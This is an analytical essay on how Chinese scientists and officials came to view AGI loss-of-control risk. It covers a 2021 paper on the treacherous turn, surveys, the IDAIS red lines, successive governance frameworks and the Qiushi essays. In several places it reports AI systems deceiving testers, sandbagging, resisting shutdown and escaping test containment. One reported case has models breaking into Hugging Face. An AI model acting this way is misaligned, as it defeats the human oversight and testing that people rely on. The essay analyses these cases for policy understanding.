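To show when control would pass to machines, they borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human abilities form a landscape in which the tasks hardest for computers are the highest ground, and a rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the task of designing intelligence. People control the design of algorithms until then, but afterwards machines take over the research, and nobody can permanently guarantee that the algorithms the machines write are reliable.

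Liu and colleagues argue that testing might not reveal the danger in time. They compare people and AGI to an employer and an agent, except that this agent can analyse its situation and adjust its behaviour, so good conduct in early tests is poor evidence of good conduct later. They take the term "treacherous turn" from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that Gates had recommended at Boao. The term describes a machine that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. They conclude that if an intelligence explosion happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

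"Default" here means the result if nobody takes precautions. The paper's conclusion recommends that humanity "design a controlled intelligence explosion" and keep the consequences within an acceptable range. This position is much closer to Huang's in 2018 than to Zhou Zhihua's.

The argument is weakest where it moves from self-improvement to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. The next design takes six months and the one after that three, so any number of generations would fit into two years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, each generation still takes a year. Liu and colleagues assume that development would speed up, and do not consider how quickly the remaining problems might get harder.

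### Opaque models, faulty software and "consciousness"

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the risk to models that nobody can interpret. Doctors can measure how often a diagnostic system is right, but if they don't know which factors it considered, they can't tell whether something irrelevant decided a particular case. Liu and colleagues also blame unreliable algorithms and hardware, citing a European rocket that failed because a number had more digits than its hardware could handle, and a Wall Street "flash crash" in which a wrong assumption led to losses of over a trillion dollars. Both examples show how much damage a small error can do, though neither involved anything like AGI.

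The remaining source of risk is a "consciousness" that people cannot control. Liu and colleagues expect a conscious AGI to understand everything it sees and hears, exchange information and gradually take over human activities. They also expect disputes about whether it is a legal subject or someone's property.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* roughly matches this analysis to an earlier Western scheme of assurance, robustness and specification. Assurance means being able to check what a system is doing, robustness means that it keeps working in unexpected conditions, and specification means that it pursues the goal its makers intended. Interpretability fits well with assurance, and reliability with robustness. Consciousness fits poorly with specification, because a machine can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious.

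The paper's account of consciousness is also confused. One passage expresses the hope that meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, will help AGI develop a consciousness like that of people. Elsewhere the paper describes consciousness as what makes a machine dangerous. The Logogram essay suggests that the word refers first to the mental structure that lets people learn from few examples, and later to something like awareness of one's situation combined with secret planning.

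### The proposed countermeasures

Liu and colleagues propose some measures for the research stage and others for when AGI is in use. Most of these measures have difficulties, several of which the authors acknowledge.

| Measure | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | Base the design on the brain, and explain deep learning mathematically | No generally accepted theory of deep learning existed |
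| Rules for actions | One network learns values and guides a second, which acts; people add explicit rules to the second | Nobody can write rules for every situation |
| Monitoring | A separate system checks each action and interrupts bad ones | The monitor has to understand what a more capable system is doing |
| Standards | Common designs, training methods, datasets and safety guarantees | Many of the benefits described are faster training, not safety |
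| Choosing motives | Give the machine a wish not to harm people before it becomes too powerful | People have to state that wish precisely |
| Teaching values | Let the machine acquire human values through simulated evolution or trial and error | Human values took millions of years to evolve |

The section on motives follows Bostrom closely. Engineers could specify goals directly, limit the machine's ambitions, start with an agent whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent, or give it a procedure for working out what is right. The paper illustrates the risk of direct goals with an AI whose goal is to make people smile, which could either make them happy or stimulate the muscles in their faces.

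The Logogram essay draws parallels between the paper and two Western lines of research: mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its internal workings, and AI control, which looks for ways to use a system safely even if nobody trusts it. The essay is much harsher about the paper's coherence. Liu and colleagues call simulated evolution a "feasible" way to give machines human values, but a paragraph later write that reproducing how those values arose would be extremely difficult, and possible only by simulating an entire brain. The essay also casts doubt on the idea that meta-learning would make a model easier to interpret, since a general mechanism for learning might be more abstract than the separate skills it replaces.

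The paper's conclusion contains another contradiction. It recommends that AGI serve people passively "rather than learning on its own initiative", but the paper earlier favours meta-learning because it would let AI acquire new knowledge automatically. The paper is more useful as an introduction to the problem than as a plan for solving it.

Liu and colleagues also complained that Chinese universities and companies cared more about developing AI than about AGI safety. They recommended international cooperation and training more specialists. By 2025, discussion of the danger had spread beyond a few computer scientists. That year a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an abstract by Yang Qingfeng, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, which compares four scientific responses to the danger.

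### Zeng Yi's survey

Between 18 May and 14 July 2021, Zeng Yi's research centre surveyed Chinese scientists and others on whether strong AI was possible and desirable. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun 2023) reported 1,032 valid responses. About 29 per cent of participants researched or developed AI, 27 per cent worked in other natural sciences, 5 per cent worked in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other professions. Sixty-three held honours from leading Chinese AI and computing organisations. Huang helped the team reach such organisations.

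More than three-quarters of the AI specialists thought strong AI could be achieved. Among all participants, 77 per cent thought people should develop it and 68 per cent thought it posed an existential risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent held both views. The 63 participants with honours were slightly more likely than the rest to favour development (79 per cent) and to see an existential risk (72 per cent). In their written answers, participants mentioned uncontrollability most often as a danger and higher productivity most often as a benefit.

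The survey was anonymous, which makes it a useful check on what Chinese experts say in public. But the researchers shared it partly through their own WeChat contacts, so the sample may not represent Chinese scientists as a whole. The question about existential risk also did not ask how likely a disaster was, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could give the same answer as someone who put it at 90 per cent.

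Zeng and Sun's comparison with foreign forecasts is unconvincing. They report that 89 per cent of participants chose one of the date options, the latest of which was "after 2120", and compare this with a foreign survey in which 90 per cent of AI scholars leaned towards about 2109. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so the 89 per cent are presumably just the people who didn't answer "never". Participants most often chose 2050.

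Zeng and Sun's report is about strong AI, and most of their survey participants wanted it. However, the Jamestown Foundation cites what appears to be the same survey as evidence that most Chinese experts have a negative view of large language models.

Zeng has since become one of China's most outspoken scientists on the danger. He told the United Nations Security Council that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In a February 2026 interview, carried by China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he explained to a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first.

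### Zhang Bo: control is already lost

The 2021 paper, like Zeng, predicted that the greatest danger would come from machines that do not yet exist. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua told the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

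Zhang Bo was talking about neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An image classifier may recognise a bus, then mistake it for something else after a change to the image too small for a person to notice. There is no written rule for a programmer to correct. This is a weaker sense of "losing control" than the one in the 2021 paper, because people can still switch the program off, even though they cannot guarantee how it will behave.

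His remedy was a new kind of AI, which Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang had described in "Towards third-generation artificial intelligence" (2020, in Chinese). The first generation, which dominated until the 1980s, used symbols and explicit rules. Its reasoning was easy to follow, but it was rigid and could do little. The second generation consists of neural networks, which can do far more but are hard to explain and easy to fool. Zhang, Zhu and Su argued that each imitates only one side of the human mind and that neither can reach real human intelligence alone. The third generation would combine them. A medical program, for example, might use a network to find a tumour in a scan, then choose a treatment by rules that a doctor could inspect.

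Such a combination would make some errors easier to find, but if the network misreads the scan, the rules will be applied correctly to a false premise. Zhang Bo has also said that intelligent machines cannot completely obey people, because they need "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". By his account, a third generation of AI could therefore be more controllable, but never fully controllable. He expects people to lose control of machines that surpass them, and wants regulators to restrict such machines.

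Zhang Bo divided the risks of existing AI into deliberate misuse (*lanyong*) and accidents (*wuyong*). He wanted legal limits and public pressure against misuse. To prevent accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance. In 2022 he considered fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) already a serious problem, but dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons.

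### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory worries more about how little effort goes into safety than about the kind of AI that companies build. In his "AI-45° Law", he recommends that safety and capability advance equally, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees.

Equal progress in capability and safety keeps the two in balance only if they were equal to begin with, and Zhou Bowen has often said that safety work lags behind. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, both scored from 0 to 100, a system with equal scores lies on the 45-degree line. If the best system today scored 60 for capability and 20 for safety, it would be 40 points below the line. If both scores then rose by 10 points a year, the system would move at 45 degrees, but after four years it would score 100 for capability and only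 60 for safety. To reach the line in those four years, safety would have to gain 80 points, twice as many as capability.

These scores are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could replace them with real ones, because capability and safety have no common unit. Whoever chooses the units can therefore decide whether a company has obeyed the law. Suppose capability means the length of the tasks an AI can finish, and safety means the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Over a year, task length rises from two hours to four, and refusals rise from 90 to 95 per cent. If the graph plots hours against percentage points, the line rises at 68 degrees and safety seems to be well ahead. If it plots minutes instead of hours, the line rises at about 2 degrees. If it counts doublings of task length and halvings of the failure rate, each has happened once, so the angle is 45 degrees.

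Safety also has several parts that can't be combined into a single score. If a model resists shutdown, refusing every request for help with a biological weapon doesn't make up for it.

The Logogram essay suggests that Zhou Bowen may have taken the idea from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Shortly before he introduced it, METR published a graph with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other. Such a graph can avoid the problem of units if it sets thresholds for release, requiring a model with a particular dangerous ability to have a particular protection. Huang's call to invest as much in handling risks as in development is also easier to check because both amounts are in yuan, though equal spending might not produce equal progress.

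Zhou Bowen's laboratory has tried to give the principle some technical content. The paper on the law arranges safety methods on a "causal ladder" with three levels. At the bottom, training makes a model behave approximately as people want. In the middle, people can intervene to control it more precisely, and at the top the model reflects on its own actions and values. The Logogram essay finds some of the placements arbitrary. Machine unlearning, which trains a model to drop unwanted knowledge or behaviour, is at the bottom, and learning from human feedback is in the middle, though both often involve similar retraining. Other entries, such as mechanistic interpretability, are research goals more than working tools.

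Zhou Bowen also wants developers to "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. His laboratory's main example is a model called SafeWork-R1, whose training does not seem fundamentally different from that of other leading models. If Zhang Bo is right about neural networks, more safety work on models like this one will reduce failures but never guarantee safety. But Zhou Bowen's approach has a large practical advantage, because developers can apply it to the systems they already have, whereas Zhang Bo's requires a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

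Huang signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, but his later view is close to Zhou Bowen's. In a 2025 interview he said that nobody should blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness, and that people should build stronger shields. The 2021 paper gives a good reason to doubt that this would work. In an intelligence explosion, AI would improve itself faster than people could improve their defences.

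### Doubts about AGI and language models

Gao Wen, the best-connected author of the 2021 paper, described AGI as a distant possibility at the World AI Conference in July 2024, Sheehan reports. At the same conference, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. Gao had not necessarily changed his mind, since one can believe both that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic and that it is far away. In 2021, he and his co-authors had written that better narrow AI alone would not produce AGI. They had looked instead to computers modelled on the brain, for which the research might take 20 years. Gao still took part in a forum on the safety of advanced AI that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, held during the conference.

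Other scientists doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI. Bin Liu of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, treated weak and strong AI as separate lines of research in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"* (2021). He cited the criticism that deep learning cannot inherently tell causes from correlations. In the discussion that Zhao recorded, the computer scientist Lin Huimin went further and said that only people could write programs, because programming needs creativity. He based this on a proof that no computer can generate a program from every possible set of requirements. The proof doesn't rule out computers writing programs for many sets of requirements, which language models now do routinely.

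Song-Chun Zhu is a different kind of sceptic, because he runs a state-backed programme to build AGI. In a January 2025 interview summarised in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that China should not simply follow the American focus on large language models, which need enormous amounts of data and computing power. He wanted China to pursue several routes at once, including models of human thinking, new algorithms and learning from "small data". Zhu's institute would benefit if money moved away from language models, but he may still be right that a field should not rely on one method.

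Zhu's and Bin Liu's arguments are about which methods could produce AGI, and neither is a reason to think it would be safe. If Zhu's preferred methods succeeded, people would still have to control the result.

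## Joint warnings with Western scientists, and how they reached official documents

Chinese scientists disagreed about how AGI might arrive, but several signed warnings about it with foreign colleagues. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun signed it. In May, Zeng also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), other leading Chinese academics and industry figures also signed the statement.

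The pause letter is better evidence of what its signatories believed than the sentence about extinction, because it asked companies to pause some of their work immediately. The sentence about extinction did not commit its signatories to any action, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it while continuing to build larger models.

In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, as co-authors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Science* published the following May. They warned that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", as Sheehan quotes them, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Huang's later call for equal investment in risks and development is stricter, because spending a third on safety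 leaves twice as much for other AI research.

Two more appeals followed in 2025. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI were among the first to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system may do. The Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a much more drastic demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

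Zeng appears to think the scientific condition is far from met. According to MIRI, he said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody had evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough. The condition about public support would be awkward to apply in China, where censors limit the debate through which people might give or refuse that support. Zeng, Guan and colleagues have proposed their own red lines, which would bind advanced AI systems and the people and organisations behind them.

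### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Most joint statements with prominent Chinese signatories come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. IDAIS publishes a list of signatories for each statement.

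| Meeting | Main message | Signatories from Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate to stop uncontrolled AI development from endangering humanity | 4: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross five red lines | 13, including Yao, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance |
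| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" that states should work on together | 11, including Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and Tang Jie |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some existing AI systems can and do undermine human control | 15, including Yao, Xue, Fu, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhu Yibo of StepFun |

Yao is the only person from a Chinese institution who signed all four. Far fewer company leaders than academics signed. Of the eight well-known company heads introduced at the start, only Zhang Peng appears on any of the lists, and nobody signed for Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the lists about China's senior academics, but very little about the companies that build most of its leading models.

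### The Beijing red lines

A red line is a capability or behaviour that, by agreement, no AI system should be allowed to reach. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five of them:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
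- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Help with weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

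The rule on deception protects the other rules, because regulators would mostly use tests to find out whether a model can copy itself or plan a cyberattack, and a model that hides its abilities would pass them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had raised the same problem in their 2021 paper.

Several of the lines depend on words that nobody has defined precisely. For example, an AI agent that rents extra computing power to finish a job slightly increases its influence, and someone would have to decide when the increase became "undue". The rule on self-improvement is clearer. It is also stricter than it looks, because it requires both human approval and human assistance, so a company that let an AI do all the work on its own successor would break the rule even if every manager had approved. Zhang Peng signed this, but by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according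 to jacquesthibs. Whether that would break the rule depends on how much of the work Zhipu's engineers would still do.

The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register all models and training runs above a certain size, and developers would have to prove that their systems were safe. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. The audit is the most demanding part, since China and the United States would both have to accept outside judgement of their laws.

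On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The report comes from the organisers' side and does not name the officials, so it is better evidence that the scientists had access to officials than that the officials agreed with the red lines.

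### Venice and Shanghai

In Venice, the scientists moved from setting limits on AI to planning the response if it crossed them. They called for international authorities that could coordinate in an AI emergency, fuller safety guarantees from developers, and more funding for research into verifying the claims of companies and states. Their statement also described AI safety as a public good, as a Chinese report with almost the same title had done two months earlier. Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers had published that report, with Xue as its lead drafter, so ideas were moving from China into the joint statements as well as from the statements into China.

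The Shanghai statement of 2025 was about deception. Earlier warnings had mostly concerned systems that did not exist yet, but the signatories now pointed to examples of current systems working against their makers' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety testing before and after release, red lines that an international body could verify, and systems that are safe by design. The signatories included, for the first time, two people from an institute under China's industry ministry, Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. As in Beijing, the scientists then took the statement to senior officials and company executives. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

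Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and influenced several arms-control treaties. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, helped host the Venice meeting, so the comparison is not neutral. It is also generous, because nuclear negotiators could count missiles and detect test explosions, but nobody can yet count or detect deception by AI systems in the same way.

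The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, is a more official channel. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers to the first version, in May 2024. China was among the governments that nominated members of the advisory panel for the February 2026 edition, according to Bengio (2026). The panel gives only technical advice and does not endorse policies, which probably makes it easier for governments that distrust each other to take part.

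### Andrew Yao's part

Yao was born in China, spent 30 years at American universities and moved to Tsinghua in 2004. The "Yao Class" he created there is one of China's most selective computing programmes, and its graduates have founded leading AI companies. Xi Jinping has publicly praised his scientific work. Yao is therefore one of the few people who can speak to Hinton and Bengio as a colleague and to Chinese officials as an honoured scientist.

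Sheehan found that Yao began to mention AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. Yao was also blunt in China, telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come either from the machines themselves or from malicious people using them. Yuan Hui had also used the phrase "a new species" at Boao in 2016, but with excitement.

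By June 2025 he was warning more specifically that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," according to the South China Morning Post, as cited by MIRI. This is a stronger claim than the one he signed in Shanghai a month later, that some systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine control. The evidence supports the Shanghai wording better. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported cases of models that deceived people to reach a goal or pretended to share human values, but such cases don't show that every sufficiently intelligent model will deceive people.

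Much of that evidence came from American companies' tests of their own models. Sheehan noted in 2024 that Chinese companies, unlike Chinese universities, had published relatively little safety research. A Chinese scientist who wanted to give officials an example of a deceptive model would often have had to use a foreign one.

### Human control in official texts, 2021 to 2025

The idea that people must stay in control of AI entered Chinese policy before any of these joint statements. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, which Xue chaired, issued six ethical norms for AI, one of which was that developers should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding, and the rules regulators wrote over the following year dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules required safety assessments, but mainly to keep politically sensitive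 or otherwise unlawful content from spreading.

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed to be able to press a stop button. Zeng addressed the same meeting. That October Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles. One of them, that AI should stay under human control, uses nearly the same words as the 2021 norms.

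IDAIS cannot be credited with this, although its first dialogue took place in the same month. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting, held near Oxford, to 18 to 20 October, and the Chinese foreign ministry's text of the initiative is dated 20 October. Officials must therefore have finished drafting before the scientists published anything. The 2021 norms are a much likelier source, so Xue and his committee may well have influenced Xi's text, but not through a joint statement with foreigners.

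The Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, went further in July 2024. The official English translation of its decision calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The clause follows one on cybersecurity in the passage on public emergencies, and the decision covers AI-generated content elsewhere. This suggests the leaders were probably thinking of large accidents or attacks rather than censorship.

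Official commentary did not settle the meaning. The Party's explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not the risk of machines escaping control. In a People's Daily article, a senior official from Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on how to control large general-purpose models. The explainer is better evidence of what the leadership meant than one provincial official's article. In 2025, however, the national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, which fits the reading of AI as a possible public disaster.

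The official account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated that list almost word for word in July 2026. Such repetition shows that a phrase has become policy and that officials across the country will copy it, but it is little evidence of how worried any of them are.

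### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit that China also attended. Within a year, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the Chinese equivalent, and some put up websites claiming the role. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide naming a national research network at the United Nations, but nothing official followed for months.

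Fu Ying announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes under the industry ministry. One of the institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tests models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has so little to do with AI safety that Singer and colleagues wonder whether it is there to represent industry. Yao, Xue and Zeng belong to the association, and Fu is closely connected to it. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

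The clearest trace of the joint statements is in the association's launch document. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". In Paris, CnAISDA asked for an international community able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version is even closer because it uses the ordinary word for distribution. The document also calls for scientific agreement on red lines. The resemblance is unsurprising because several of the same people were involved both times, but it shows that they carried a proposal from an unofficial meeting into a body that, in Fu's words, had government support.

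The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. Because a threshold is a measurable limit, the foreign audience got the firmer commitment. The association's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

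Singer and colleagues conclude that the association mainly represents China abroad. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. By comparison, the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Singer and colleagues think the scientists involved are sincerely worried, but that the government backed them largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions.

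### Three versions of loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework shows more clearly how official thinking changed, because it has described loss of control in three versions over two years. The framework, drafted under the internet regulator's guidance, lists AI risks and recommends responses, but it is not a law. The Straits Times summarises the relevant parts of the first two versions, and MIRI quotes version 3.0.

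| Version | Loss of control | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control | First explicit scenario of this kind in the framework |
| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might do these things after a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence | A cause for the danger, and a principle of "preventing loss of control" |
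| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement, and might outrun human control | Present evidence, including reports of models that resist shutdown or break out of containment |

In version 1.0 the drafters said only that they could not rule out the scenario. Self-replication and power-seeking had been among the Beijing red lines six months earlier. Self-awareness had not, and its inclusion recalls the debates at Boao and the term "consciousness" in the 2021 paper. Version 1.0 thus combined the international scientists' concerns with an older idea that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous.

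The danger described in version 2.0 is harder to prepare for because it involves a "leap" in an AI's abilities. Regulators can tighten the rules if abilities grow slowly, but after a sudden jump the rules may already be too weak. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and described AI "breaking loose".

Version 3.0 says that AI "has demonstrated" recursive self-improvement, whereas earlier versions described what future systems might do. It also lists disobedience and deception as risks of the models themselves, and mentions industry reports of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, compiled these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, and presumably chose the most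 encouraging ones. Even the quoted passage says only that a possible loss of control "demands attention and vigilance", and does not predict one.

### Agents, an escape and Xi's speech

In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and undoing improper actions, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside poisoned training data and system vulnerabilities. The phrase covers both an agent that deletes the wrong files and one that evades its owner. This is closer to Zhang Bo's everyday sense of losing control than to a contest for power between people and machines, and engineers can work on it now.

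Xi used the same language when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that because AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". His 2023 initiative had asked for human control as a principle, but in this speech he described preventing its loss as a continuing task for governments.

OpenAI then disclosed that two of its models had escaped from their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 July, Zhong Yan wrote in a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that what people had long feared had finally happened. He compared the models to a student who climbs out of the examination hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. He explained that they had no malice and were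 only pursuing a goal, and illustrated this with Bostrom's imaginary AI that covers the Earth in paper clips.

Zhong's explanation is much better than most of those offered at Boao because it does not assume that the machine is conscious. He also reported the dissenting view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. But he drew a convenient political lesson, writing that the escape proved that Washington leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. In August British testers found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the limits of their test environment, which suggests that the problem is not specific to American AI.

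### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November the print edition of *Qiushi* carried an essay on the difficulties of governing AI, signed Qing Yuan. The essay states that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and risks to human survival could appear.

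Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, as jacquesthibs reports. According to the same post, this may be only the journal's own view, and the essay's term *zhineng baofa* is ambiguous. It can mean an "intelligence explosion" in the technical sense, but some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a burst of progress. The ambiguity matters less because the author says outright that AI could acquire unexpected goals and threaten human survival.

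The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It comes at the end of a paragraph about dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay gives far more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow and fragmented international rules, and foreign export controls. Its remedies include firm safety limits and human control, but not slowing AI down. It suggests that countries build trust by starting with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health. That is sensible diplomacy, but it is a strange place to start for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon.

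Eleven days later the journal's website ran a shortened version that dropped the remedies but kept the sentence about human survival, so the editors evidently did not regret publishing it. Their decision doesn't settle whether the leadership shares the view, since they work for the same journal. The essay also quotes Xi's July speech at length, but Xi does not mention an intelligence explosion in the quoted passages. The most likely reading is that the Party now permits its theorists to describe AI as a possible threat to human survival but has not told officials to act on that description.

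### How far the scientists caused the change

The evidence that the scientists influenced official documents is mostly overlapping personnel and similar wording. Xue chaired the committee that wrote about human control two years before Xi did. Scientists presented the red lines to officials in March 2024, and self-replication and power-seeking were in the government-guided framework by September. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and think that the group's association may since have influenced the leadership. None of this proves that a particular meeting changed any document. By 2024, drafters could also have found self-replication listed as a risk in dozens of foreign papers.

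The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 explains the timing better than any scientist's influence does. The 2021 norms and the paper that Gao Wen and Huang co-authored had little visible effect for more than a year. After the release, the Beijing academy held a full day of discussion on the safety of advanced AI, Yao began to speak more urgently, and diplomats took up the subject. Western scientists became more outspoken in the same months for the same reason. Some of the scientists' apparent influence on Chinese officials may therefore be both groups reacting to ChatGPT.

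China's wish to take part in international talks is the best explanation for CnAISDA. Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 without China. Three months later, China had a body that could talk to the others. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and that they gave up nothing by signing the Bletchley Declaration. But this wish cannot explain everything, because the agent guidelines are addressed to Chinese developers and the framework recommends what people should do inside China.

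Fear for public order explains more of what the domestic texts say. The Third Plenum grouped AI with food scares and epidemics, and the *Qiushi* article began with faked recordings that had stirred up public opinion in several countries. The Party already monitors the population for signs of unrest, so it did not need computer scientists to explain that forged video and failing power stations are dangerous. On its own, it would have had much less reason to write about machines that copy themselves, seek power or hide their abilities from testers. Those ideas came from the research literature, and Yao, Xue, Zeng and their colleagues were best placed to bring them to officials.

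The scientists have had less success getting their proposed measures adopted. The leadership still holds that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which Sheehan often heard Chinese policy advisers say. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that the association had not yet led to rigorous safety testing of China's most advanced models. The 2026 agent guidelines partly meet the scientists' demands, but registering large training runs, international audits and spending a third of research budgets on safety do not appear in any of these official texts.

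## Company safety pledges and what AI firms did about them, 2024 to 2026

China has not required its AI companies to register large training runs or to say when they would stop developing a dangerous model, but some companies have made voluntary promises about severe risks. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul AI summit, Zhipu joined 15 foreign organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a similar domestic pledge without the strictest Seoul promise.

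### What Zhipu promised at Seoul

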